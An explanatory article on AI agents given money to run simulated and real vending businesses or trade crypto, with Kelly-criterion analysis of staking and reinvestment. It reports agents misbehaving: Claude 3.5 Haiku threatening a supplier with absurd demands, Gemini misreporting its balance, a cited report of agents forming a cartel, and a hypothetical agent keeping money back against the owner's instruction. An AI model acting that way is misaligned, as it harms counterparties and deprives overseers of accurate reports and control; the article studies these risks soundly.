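# Language-model agents scored on money: what business simulations, a real shop and trading contests show about compounding

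## What are these experiments, and what would count as compounding?

A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since early 2025, a few companies and research groups have tested these models by giving them starting money, a way to buy and sell, and an instruction to make a profit. They then counted what the models held at the end. Some tests used simulated businesses, one used a small refrigerator of snacks in a San Francisco office, and others used trading accounts on live markets.

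The results are in dollars, which makes them easy to rank but also easy to overinterpret. A model that turns $500 into several thousand has made money, but it may not have compounded, meaning that it reinvested its gains to produce further gains. Even a model that compounded once, because someone told it to make money, may have no general tendency to compound.

### Agents, harnesses and runs

A language model only produces text, so to run a shop it needs a program that turns its text into actions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest such program as a loop: the model calls a tool, the program returns the result, and the model chooses its next tool based on the task and what has happened so far. A tool might send an email, check the bank balance or let a day pass. In this field, a language model running in such a loop is called an agent.

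The harness is everything in the loop apart from the model: the prompt (the written instructions), the tools, the memory, and the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. In most of Backlund and Petersson's experiments, the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own history (a token is a word or a piece of one), in runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent could use older facts, such as a supplier's price, only if it had written them down and later looked them up. An agent that has lost track of an unpaid order will manage its capital badly, whatever its inclinations.

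So an agent's score reflects both the model and its harness, a point Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded the testing company Andon Labs, said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they use one simple harness for every model to avoid favouring any of them. They conceded that they may have accidentally picked a harness that suits some models better than others.

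A run is one complete attempt by one model, from starting sum to final score. Models behave differently from run to run even when the set-up is the same, so Andon Labs gives each model five runs and averages the scores. With so few runs, a single unusual one can distort the average. If four runs end where they began, at $500, and the other reaches $10,000, the average is $2,400, which isn't close to any of the five results. Compounding makes this problem worse because later growth multiplies the effect of early luck.

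Anthropic's guide also distinguishes the outcome of a run, the state of things when it stops, from the transcript, the full record of what the agent did. A dollar score is an outcome, so to find out whether an agent reinvested, someone has to read the transcript or at least follow the accounts day by day.

### A simulated business, a real shop and a trading account

Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, is the main simulated business. The agent orders goods by email from suppliers, stocks a vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee, while software simulates the suppliers and customers. Its successor, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. Simulation lets testers give many models the same task and repeat it, but the customers are simulated by a formula, so they don't haggle, joke or make odd requests.

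For the real shop, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small automated store in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists the equipment as a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent researched products on the web, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the store and, without the agent knowing, also played the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who are not typical of the public. Andon Labs has since expanded the project. It counted seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the project's expansion into AI-run stores and cafés. In a newer Andon Labs test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up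 with their own businesses and compete for real profit.

Trading involves no inventory, suppliers or customers. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in the autumn of 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade contracts on the prices of cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the harness sent each model fresh market data and the state of its account every two to three minutes. The model replied with an order to buy, sell, hold or close, and chose the size of the position itself. It could also use leverage, which means holding a position larger than its own capital and multiplies both gains and losses. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) built a similar live trading environment for research. They argue that the usual tests, with fixed questions and answers, miss decision-making under uncertainty.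 That criticism is fair, but over a short contest in a live market, good luck can look the same as good judgment.

### Two ways to count the money

The two versions of Vending-Bench would give different scores to a vending business that ends its last day with $300 in the bank, $40 in cash still inside the machine, and unsold stock that cost $160 wholesale.

| Item | Amount | Net worth | Final balance |
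|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash in the bank | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Cash still in the machine | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Unsold stock, at wholesale price | $160 | $160 | $0 |
| Score | | $500 | $300 |

The main score in Backlund and Petersson's original Vending-Bench is net worth, which is cash plus the value of what the business owns. Vending-Bench 2 uses only the final balance, which is the cash in the bank at the end (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

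The choice of score changes what a sensible agent should do. If our shopkeeper spends another $100 on stock on the last afternoon, its net worth stays at $500 while its final balance drops to $200. An agent scored on final balance should therefore sell down its stock as the end approaches. If it stops buying in the last weeks, it may simply have understood the scoring. Net worth, by contrast, counts crates of a drink that nobody buys at full cost, so an agent can hoard stock without immediately lowering its score.

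The value of a trading account is closer to net worth. Nof1's account value includes gains and losses on open positions, so it values them at current market prices rather than at what the agent paid. Those prices can change before the agent closes the positions.

### Income, accumulation and compounding

Compounding is growth in which gains are reinvested, so that each period's gain is proportional to the sum already held. If a shop makes a profit of $30 a day and the owner withdraws it every evening, the shop provides a steady income but its capital never changes. If the profit stays in the bank, it accumulates, but the balance still grows by only $30 a day because the money already there isn't used to earn more. The table compares two businesses that start with $500, one adding $30 a day and the other growing by 1% a day.

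| Day | Adding $30 a day | Growing 1% a day | That day's gain at 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $530 | $505 | $5 |
| 30 | $1,400 | $674 | $7 |
| 100 | $3,500 | $1,352 | $13 |
| 200 | $6,500 | $3,658 | $36 |
| 300 | $9,500 | $9,894 | $98 |
| 365 | $11,450 | $18,892 | $187 |

The compounding business trails the other for about 294 days. At day 100 it would be well behind, and at day 300 the two would be hard to tell apart from their final figures alone. A high or middling score is therefore weak evidence of whether a business is compounding.

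Growth counts as compounding here only if the larger capital produces the larger gain. A curve that bends upward doesn't establish this, because sales in a simulated shop can also rise when summer comes or when the agent finds the right price for cola. Compounding usually happens through reinvestment, which means spending earnings on something meant to raise later earnings, such as a wider range of products or a second machine. Replacing the cans that sold yesterday only maintains the working capital, the money in stock and orders that keeps the business selling. A shop can do that for a year without growing.

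Some settings permit much more compounding than others. A vending machine has a fixed number of slots and a limited number of passers-by. Early on, an agent short of cash can use its profit to stock more goods and sell more. Once the machine is full, the agent has almost no use for another thousand dollars. In Project Vend, the prompt included rough capacities for the machine and the storeroom and an instruction not to order far beyond them.

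At the scale of these contests, a trading account has no comparable ceiling. A 10% gain on a $20,000 position is twice the gain on a $10,000 one, so an agent that keeps staking the same share of its account will compound its gains or losses without any special plan. It still has to choose the right share. The Kelly fraction is a formula for the share that makes wealth grow fastest over many favourable bets. Even an agent that buys one coin and holds it gets proportional growth if the price keeps rising by the same percentage, though it has no reinvestment strategy.

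### Skill, obedience and disposition

If the accounts do show compounding, the agent may simply be skilled at finding cheap suppliers, setting prices and remembering what it ordered. It may be obedient, pursuing profit because the prompt asks for it. Or it may have a compounding disposition, a stable tendency, across settings and beyond what the instruction asks, to increase capital for further growth. These explanations can all be true at once, and a high score probably requires some skill in any case, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when the instruction changes.

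Suppose the agent were instead told to keep the shop open for a year, hold about $500, and send everything above that to the owner. A skilled and obedient agent would end the year with about $500, having earned a lot for the owner. An agent with a compounding disposition would tend to keep money back, or find reasons why the business needed a larger reserve. Ranking the agents by their final balances would put the disobedient one first.

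The well-known experiments instead told their agents to make money. Project Vend's prompt included the line "Your task is to generate profits," and Nof1 gave its traders the single goal of maximising profit and loss. An obedient agent and an acquisitive one would therefore try to do the same thing. The prompts also shape caution. Project Vend told its agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and Nof1 showed each trader its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, to discourage recklessness. An agent that holds back cash under such a prompt may be cautious by habit or may just be following the prompt.

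Low scores are ambiguous too. Petersson recalled in the Latent Space interview that he and Backlund had wanted the agent running the office shop to act like an entrepreneur and weigh a customer's request against demand before stocking anything. Instead, it behaved like an assistant and did what people asked. He attributed this to training. If he is right, a model can have much of the knowledge that a shopkeeper needs and still earn little, because its habit of being helpful conflicts with the instruction to make money.

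### Why test whether a model can acquire capital?

Commercial curiosity, convenience and safety all motivate these experiments. Petersson likes dollar scores because a model can always make more money, whereas an exam stops being informative once everyone scores near 100%. The safety motive is older than the benchmark. Before it built Vending-Bench, Andon Labs had been running unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic among its early customers. Backlund and Petersson's paper describes acquiring capital and managing resources as dual-use abilities, needed for many valuable applications and also in many hypothetical scenarios where AI poses risks. They admit that developers may train their models to do well on the benchmark and so strengthen the ability it is meant to monitor, but they judged the warning worth that risk.

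Anthropic's account of Project Vend warns more specifically that people with bad intentions could use such agents to finance themselves, and that more capable AI systems may one day have reasons of their own to gather resources without human oversight. Andon Labs gave a similar justification when it opened its business-running software to outsiders in September 2026. According to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*, the company wants the public, researchers and policymakers to know how far AI systems can acquire resources by running businesses, so that they can decide where in society AI belongs.

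The difference between obedience and disposition matters more once training is involved. Anthropic suggests that, in the longer term, developers might improve shopkeeping agents by rewarding sound business decisions through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the reward were revenue or growth, training could produce better pricing, closer attention to an owner's instructions, or a general tendency to increase whatever capital the model controls. All three would raise the score in the shop, but only the general tendency would lead the model to seek growth in a task where nobody had asked for it.

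## How much should an agent stake or reinvest to score well?

An agent deciding how much of its account to put into one trade, or how much cash to spend on an untried product, faces a problem that mathematicians first worked out for gamblers. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before anyone else and can still bet at the original odds. If the wire never errs, he should bet everything, and his money doubles with each game. If it sometimes errs, betting everything still gives him the highest expected capital, but the first wrong message leaves him with nothing. Kelly therefore asked what fraction of his money the gambler should bet.

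### The Kelly fraction

In a simple betting game, a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of his wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f when he wins and by 1 − f when he loses. In a typical run of five bets, he wins three and loses two. If he stakes 20% each time, he ends with 1.2³ × 0.8² = 1.106 times his money, a gain of about 11%. If he stakes 40%, he ends with 1.4³ × 0.6² = 0.988 times his money, a loss of about 1% even though the coin favours him.

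Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition. If p is the chance of winning, the average change in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is the log growth. Over a long series of bets, the law of large numbers brings the gambler's actual growth rate close to g(f). To find the best stake, set the slope of g to zero:

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

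Multiplying out gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), which simplifies to f = 2p − 1, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For the 60/40 coin, f is 20%. When p is one half or less, the best stake on heads is zero. This case matters for trading agents, which may have no edge.

The table shows what happens over 100 bets with different stakes.

| Stake on each bet | Log growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Mean wealth after 100 bets |
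|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.50% | 4.5 times the start | 7.2 times the start |
| 20% | 2.01% | 7.5 times | 50 times |
| 30% | 1.47% | 4.4 times | 339 times |
| 40% | −0.24% | 0.78 times | 2,200 times |
| 50% | −3.40% | 0.03 times | 13,781 times |
| 100% | −∞ | 0 | about 83 million times |

Stakes of 10% and 30% give nearly the same log growth, but the larger stake brings much bigger swings. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, conclude that nobody should bet more than the Kelly fraction, since growth and security both fall beyond it. Log growth on this coin reaches zero at a stake of about 39%. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, credits Dubins and Savage with noticing this kind of threshold. A gambler's wealth almost surely grows without limit at stakes below the threshold and almost surely shrinks towards nothing at stakes above it.

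If a winning bet pays B dollars for each dollar staked, the Kelly fraction is (Bp − q)/B, or the edge divided by the odds, where p is the chance of winning and q the chance of losing. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, compares bets that all return $1.14 on average for each dollar staked. The Kelly fraction is 14% at even money but only 2.8% at five to one. He also cites a lottery scheme with an expected profit of 82.7% in which a player with $10 million should buy just 65 one-dollar tickets. By the same logic, an agent should risk less on a product that will probably flop but might sell very well than on a steady seller with the same expected return.

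The formula depends on knowing the odds. Suppose the coin lands heads 55% of the time but the gambler believes it is 60%. He stakes 20% of his money when he should stake 10%, and his log growth drops to almost zero. An agent that applied the formula correctly but was slightly overconfident could also have almost no growth. Ziemba and MacLean warn that errors in estimating average returns make the strategy dangerous.

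### Expected wealth and staking everything

A gambler's expected wealth is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each dollar staked on the 60/40 coin returns $1.20 on average, so a gambler who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything on every flip.

After ten such bets, his expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times what he started with. His chance of having any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If he wins all ten, he has 1,024 times his starting sum, and that outcome accounts for the entire average.

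The same thing happens less dramatically at smaller stakes. In the table, the gambler who stakes 20% ends with a median of 7.5 times his money and a mean of 50 times, because a few very lucky sequences pull the mean up. Someone who plays only once is much more likely to end up near the median than near the mean.

### Leverage

A trader who uses leverage needs a version of the formula that allows fractions above one. Let L be the size of a position divided by the trader's capital, μ the asset's expected annual return, r the interest rate on cash, and σ the asset's volatility, the standard deviation of its annual return. For a trader who keeps adjusting the position as prices move, log growth is approximately

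g(L) = r + L(μ − r) − L²σ²/2.

The last term is the growth lost to volatility. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99 cents of each dollar, and the loss grows with the square of the swings. Growth is highest where the slope is zero, at L = (μ − r)/σ², the excess return divided by the variance. For an asset expected to beat cash by 5% a year with a volatility of 20%, that is a position of 1.25 times the trader's capital. A cryptocurrency with a volatility of 60% would need to have an expected return 360% a year above cash for leverage of ten to maximize growth.

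The return in this formula has to be the ordinary arithmetic average. Elm Wealth (2017), a wealth manager, makes this point about the Merton rule, a closely related formula for sizing investments. Volatility has already lowered the compound return, so a trader who used it would count that reduction twice and take too small a position.

According to *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (Brockwell, 2023), growth at the best leverage exceeds the cash rate by half the square of the Sharpe ratio, the measure of return per unit of risk that Nof1 showed its trading agents. But doubling a position doubles both its excess return and its volatility, so the ratio doesn't change, and an agent can use it to judge how good its bets are but not whether they are too big.

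The positions that the Kelly formula recommends can be alarmingly large. *Long-term capital growth* (MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba, 2024) calls this the method's main disadvantage. *Maximizing growth without risking bankruptcy* (2006), a post on a trader's blog, gives an example in which the formula recommends leverage of 12.5. At that level, a sudden 8% fall would wipe out the account. The post says short-term fluctuations won't bankrupt a Kelly trader, but this is true only if he can cut his position while the price is falling, which he can't do when it drops all at once.

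Many practitioners bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount instead. In the continuous formula, half the Kelly leverage keeps three-quarters of the growth above the cash rate with half the volatility. It also leaves room for error. If a trader overestimates his excess return by a factor of two, half Kelly puts him at the right leverage, while full Kelly would give him no growth above the cash rate.

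### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that not every investor should aim to maximise log growth. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971), he attacked the belief that maximising log growth at each step comes close to maximising expected utility over a long sequence, where utility is the value a person places on each level of wealth. Samuelson accepted that a Kelly bettor usually finishes ahead, and wrote in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) that such a bettor will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He denied that this gave him a reason to change his bets, because the unlikely outcomes might matter more to him than the likely ones.

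In letters to Ziemba, he made the point with three investors. Each splits their money between cash, which earns nothing, and a stock that is equally likely to turn each dollar into $4 or 25 cents. Tom values wealth by its square root and puts everything into the stock. Dick values wealth by its logarithm, which makes him the Kelly investor, and puts in half. Harriet, whose utility is minus one divided by her wealth, hates losses the most and puts in two-ninths. After one good period and one bad one, Dick is up 56%, Harriet is up 39% and Tom is back where he began.

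Over a long enough series, Dick will almost surely be ahead of both Tom and Harriet. But Harriet would be worse off by her own standard if she copied him, however long the series. Tom would be worse off too, because he'd give up the chance of an enormous fortune, which he values more than Dick does.

Kelly had already granted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich. But he chose the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insisted that the choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* similarly treats log growth as the rate at which one person's wealth grows over time. It also warns that people can use an arbitrary choice of utility to justify reckless behaviour.

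The strongest theorems in favor of the Kelly strategy are Breiman's. He showed that it takes the least expected time to reach a wealth target as the target becomes very large, and that the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of someone using an essentially different strategy grows without limit. Neither result refutes Samuelson's objection, because he had already conceded that Kelly wins in the long run. According to Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, Samuelson is right about an investor who values the final sum, however long the game lasts, but the Kelly strategy is best in the long run for one who values the growth rate achieved.

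Another defence of Kelly's strategy works for any number of bets. In *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, Finkelstein and Whitley divide the wealth from any other strategy by the wealth from Kelly's, and show that the expected value of this ratio is never above one. This result is weak in the coin game, where the expected ratio after one toss is exactly one for every stake on heads. For example, a gambler who stakes everything has either 2/1.2 times the Kelly bettor's wealth, with probability 0.6, or nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish Kelly's strategy from staking everything on every toss, which almost certainly ends in ruin.

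Ziemba accepts Samuelson's mathematics but defends the method's practical value. He reports a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. The table gives the results of 1,000 trials for full Kelly stakes and for stakes half that size.

| Final wealth | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest | $18 | $145 |
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean | $48,135 | $13,069 |
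| Trials ending above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Trials ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Someone who needs the $1,000 might sensibly choose half Kelly, even though its median is less than half as large.

Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (2025) that, for most of the standard utility functions, the best long-run choice depends on sequences of outcomes whose probability approaches zero as the horizon grows. The exception is logarithmic utility, for which the best choice depends on typical sequences. They also prove that an investor with any of the other utility functions behaves like a Kelly bettor with distorted beliefs. On the 60/40 coin, Harriet would stake about 10%, as a Kelly bettor would if he thought the chance of heads was 55%. Tom would stake about 38%, as if the chance of heads were 69%.

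This makes it hard to infer an agent's attitude to risk from its bets. An agent that stakes 10% may be cautious, or it may be a Kelly bettor that underestimates its chance of winning. To tell which, an observer needs to know what probability the agent assigned to winning and what it was trying to maximise. An instruction to make as much profit as possible doesn't settle the second question.

### How the scoring rule changes the best policy

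Andon Labs averages the results of five runs for each Vending-Bench score. To maximise its expected score, an agent should maximise expected money, which in the coin game means staking everything. With ten tosses in each run, all five runs would end at zero about 97% of the time, and in the other 3% the average would be at least 205 times the starting sum. Scoring by the median of many runs would favour stakes close to the Kelly fraction. Similarly, when a model is trained on its results, rewarding average dollars encourages larger stakes than rewarding the average logarithm of wealth.

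Rankings can make large risks worthwhile for a different reason, which Breiman's work on fixed targets helps explain. Suppose a gambler has ten tosses of the 60/40 coin in which to quadruple his money. Because the bets pay even money, his final wealth, averaged with equal weight over all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, must equal his starting sum. He can therefore quadruple his money on at most 256 sequences, and to reach that maximum he must end with nothing on the rest. His best plan is to bet so that he hits the target on the 256 most likely sequences, which are those with the most heads. This plan succeeds about 48% of the time. A Kelly bettor needs at least nine heads to quadruple his money, which happens less than 5% of the time.

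Breiman proved that the gap between Kelly staking and the best plan closes as the number of bets grows, but it closes slowly. With 100 tosses, the best plan quadruples the gambler's money about 91% of the time, compared with about 62% for Kelly staking.

To win a contest, an agent has to beat its best rival. Suppose six agents each bet on ten tosses of their own 60/40 coin, and only first place wins a prize. If all six use the Kelly fraction, each has a one-in-six chance of winning. If one of them instead aims for 2.76 times its starting money, just above what a Kelly bettor holds after eight heads in ten tosses, and the other five keep using the Kelly fraction, it reaches that target about 62% of the time and wins the contest about 49% of the time, but loses everything 38% of the time. So the winner of a short contest may have had no better judgment than the others.

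This reasoning depends on the number of contestants and the length of the contest. Samuelson agreed that in a long contest between two investors, Dick would almost surely beat either Tom or Harriet. An agent's position also matters. An agent far ahead near the end should stop taking risks, while one far behind has little to lose by taking more.

A fixed end date matters much more for reinvestment, which takes time to pay back, than for bets that settle immediately. A Kelly bettor stakes 20% on the last toss just as on the first. But suppose an agent starts with $500 of equipment that earns 1% of its cost each day and has no resale value, and the score is the final balance after 365 days. A dollar spent on more equipment takes 100 days to earn back, so the agent should reinvest everything until about day 265 and then save. It would finish with about $7,000, compared with $1,825 if it never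 reinvested and nothing if it reinvested until the last day. Stock that sells within a few days pays back much faster, so a shop should keep buying it until much closer to the end.

Some businesses also run out of profitable things to buy. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should make the bet with the highest expected gain, because no loss can reduce what he can stake the next week. The operator of a full vending machine is in a similar position, with no room to reinvest profits in more stock. If nobody will accept a bet above $100 on the 60/40 coin, a gambler who stakes 20% of his wealth reaches that limit at $500. Beyond that, his expected gain stays at $20 a bet however rich he becomes.

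People seem to adjust to this difference. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* describes an experiment in which subjects took risks roughly as a logarithmic investor would when gains multiplied, and moved towards maximising expected money when gains added up. A shopkeeping agent may need to make the same adjustment within a single run. While it is short of cash, the size of each order matters a great deal, because one bad order can leave it unable to restock or pay its daily fee. Once it has far more cash than the machine can use, a bad order costs it only the price of the goods.

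## How well do agents manage money in Vending-Bench?

Agents in the first Vending-Bench often lost track of how much money they had and whether their last bet had paid off, two things the gambler in Kelly's problem always knows. In early 2025, many runs failed because the agent misread a delivery date, sometimes with most of the starting $500 still in the bank. By November 2026, the best average score had reached $16,484 in a harder version of the test, and the leading agents worked steadily through a whole simulated year.

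### A machine with twelve slots

The agent in the original test starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. If it does nothing, the fee uses up its money in 250 days. A run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The machine has four rows of three slots, two rows for small items and two for large ones.

To get stock, the agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. If an address belongs to a real company, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a reply using search results about that company, and the agent receives it the next day. An order must include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they do. A second agent does the physical work of filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices,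 following written instructions from the main agent.

Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what sold. Backlund and Petersson stopped each run at 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time. An agent that used fewer messages per day therefore ran for more simulated days. OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longest, at 222 days.

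The software works out each product's daily sales in five steps. The figures for a can of soda below are invented.

1. GPT-4o gives the product a reference price, a base level of sales, and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Suppose these are $2.00, six cans a day and 1.5.
2. The software compares the agent's price with the reference price. At $2.40, the soda is 20% too dear, so sales fall by 20% × 1.5 = 30%, to 4.2 cans.
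3. It multiplies the result by factors for the day of the week, the month and the weather. A sunny weekend in June might add half, making 6.3 cans.
4. It adjusts for the choice of products in the machine. A good variety raises sales, and too many options can cut them by up to half.
5. It adds random noise, rounds the number and limits it to the cans in the machine. If the agent has loaded only five, it sells five at most.

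None of these steps depends on how much money the agent has. More cash helps only if the agent uses it to fill empty slots, improve the selection or buy more cheaply.

### The scores of 2025

The table gives results for six of the nine models, with five runs each, and for one person. The gain per unit is the average gain over $500 divided by the average number of units sold, so it reflects the daily fee and the failed runs as well as the profit on each item.

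| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Gain per unit | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | $1.10 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | $0.49 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | $1.00 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | $0.25 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | $0.17 | 73% |
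| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | loss | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | loss | 50% |

The human played for five hours through a chat window, with the same tools as the models and no prior knowledge of the task. They negotiated prices, tried many products and looked up sales statistics, but didn't notice, as Sonnet did, that sales were better on certain days. The human sold about five items a day over 67 simulated days, while Sonnet averaged about 15 a day until its sales stopped. GPT-4o mini sold more than the human but charged too little to make much money.

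Sonnet's average combines very different results. Only three of its five runs ended with more than $500, and the other two finished between $476 and $500, so the top three must have averaged about $3,370, four times the human's result. o3-mini made money in four of its five runs, but much less than Sonnet. The average gain for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came entirely from one run, while the other four failed within days without selling anything.

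Backlund and Petersson rank the models by mean net worth. The human would come first if ranked by worst run, but that comparison is unfair to the models because each had five runs and the human had only one. The human told them that going bankrupt would be very unlikely even over many runs, which is plausible but is a guess based on that single run.

Worst runs are also a poor measure in this version because the clock mostly moves when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that gives up stops paying the daily fee. Sonnet's lowest score, $476, is the starting sum less twelve daily fees. GPT-4o had a lower minimum, even though it sold at least 108 items in every run. An agent that gave up in the second week therefore scored higher than one that traded badly for two months.

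### Orders that hadn't arrived

Sonnet's best run looks like competent shopkeeping. In one email it ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, noting that it had 46 left and was selling six or seven a day, with peaks of eight to ten at weekends. So it had about a week's supply and was buying roughly nine days more. It tracked its other products the same way throughout the run.

In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the same model never managed to stock the machine. It told the second agent to load goods that hadn't arrived yet, and got an error. It also misread the rules, writing that the business would fail after ten days without sales, but only unpaid fees could end the run. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, emailed an imaginary executive team, and announced that the business had closed. The $2 fee kept coming out of its account, and after losing $24 this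 way, it addressed a report of "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The harness kept prompting it to continue, and it kept replying that there was no business left to run.

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began with the same small mistake about delivery times. A supplier's confirmation email gives an expected arrival date, and the agent treats the goods as delivered that morning, although they may not come until later in the day. When the attempt to load them fails, the agent looks for something to fix, whereas a person would probably check the storeroom again that evening.

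Models responded to the mistake in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent weeks threatening a supplier over a $272.50 order that had in fact arrived, and ended by demanding $30,926.50 within one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its starting money. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary prose, which the harness couldn't execute, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Recovery was rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash managed it in one case. After declaring the business dead and writing hundreds of useless replies, it inferred from the date of an old email that its goods had arrived after it first tried to load them, and it resumed selling.

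Backlund and Petersson found only a weak link between when a model's 30,000-token context filled up, which could make it forget things, and when it stopped selling. The correlation between the two dates was 0.167 across the nine models. Sonnet's context was full on day 51 on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before its context filled on day 32. The researchers concluded that longer inputs alone couldn't explain the breakdowns.

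That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its context didn't fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are also identical for both net worth and units sold, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. But even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a full context causes the failures, since a model that writes little each day might both fill its context later and go longer before failing.

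The individual failures are better evidence, since an agent that misreads a delivery date in its second week hasn't yet filled its context window. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, it did worse with more. The agents also made poor use of the notes meant to make up for a short context. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never reread one.

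The researchers also varied the starting balance and the daily fee. With $100 instead of $500, GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items, because the daily fee left it little time to get a first order in. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. Removing the daily fee didn't raise sales, and the agent often just waited from one day to the next.

### A year among hostile suppliers

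Andon Labs used lessons from real vending machines to make Vending-Bench 2 harder. The starting money, daily fee and ten-day limit stay the same, but each run now lasts a full year unless the agent goes bankrupt, so an agent that does nothing will go bankrupt before the year ends. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries run late, suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. However, the agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

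The prompt casts the agent as Charles Paxton, who runs one outdoor vending machine in San Francisco for a company called Vendings and Stuff. It includes the instruction "Do whatever it takes" and states that only the bank balance after one year will count. Andon Labs says it clarified the scoring so that agents would know what to aim for.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, adds that payments are irreversible, the context holds 69,000 tokens, and the agent pays $100 per million output tokens. That charge seems inconsistent with Andon Labs' statement that a run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost the agent at least $6,000. The two figures probably refer to different sets of tokens.

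Scores from the two versions of Vending-Bench aren't directly comparable. Sonnet's $2,218 includes the value of unsold stock and comes from runs of uneven length, while a score in the second version is the agent's cash after 365 days of dealing with worse suppliers.

### From $5,478 to $16,484

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro with an average of just over $8,000, Futurism reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Other models have since taken the record four times.

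| Record holder | Average final balance | Spread given by Andon Labs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | $16,484 | – |

The latest figure, $16,484, comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short item from a Chinese technology outlet reporting Andon Labs' results. It is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn. The figure may already be out of date, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out within three days of the item, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

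Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores and finds that they rise by $822 a month. This probably overstates the trend a little, because the September leaderboard had 63 entries and the highest of so many average scores will usually include some luck.

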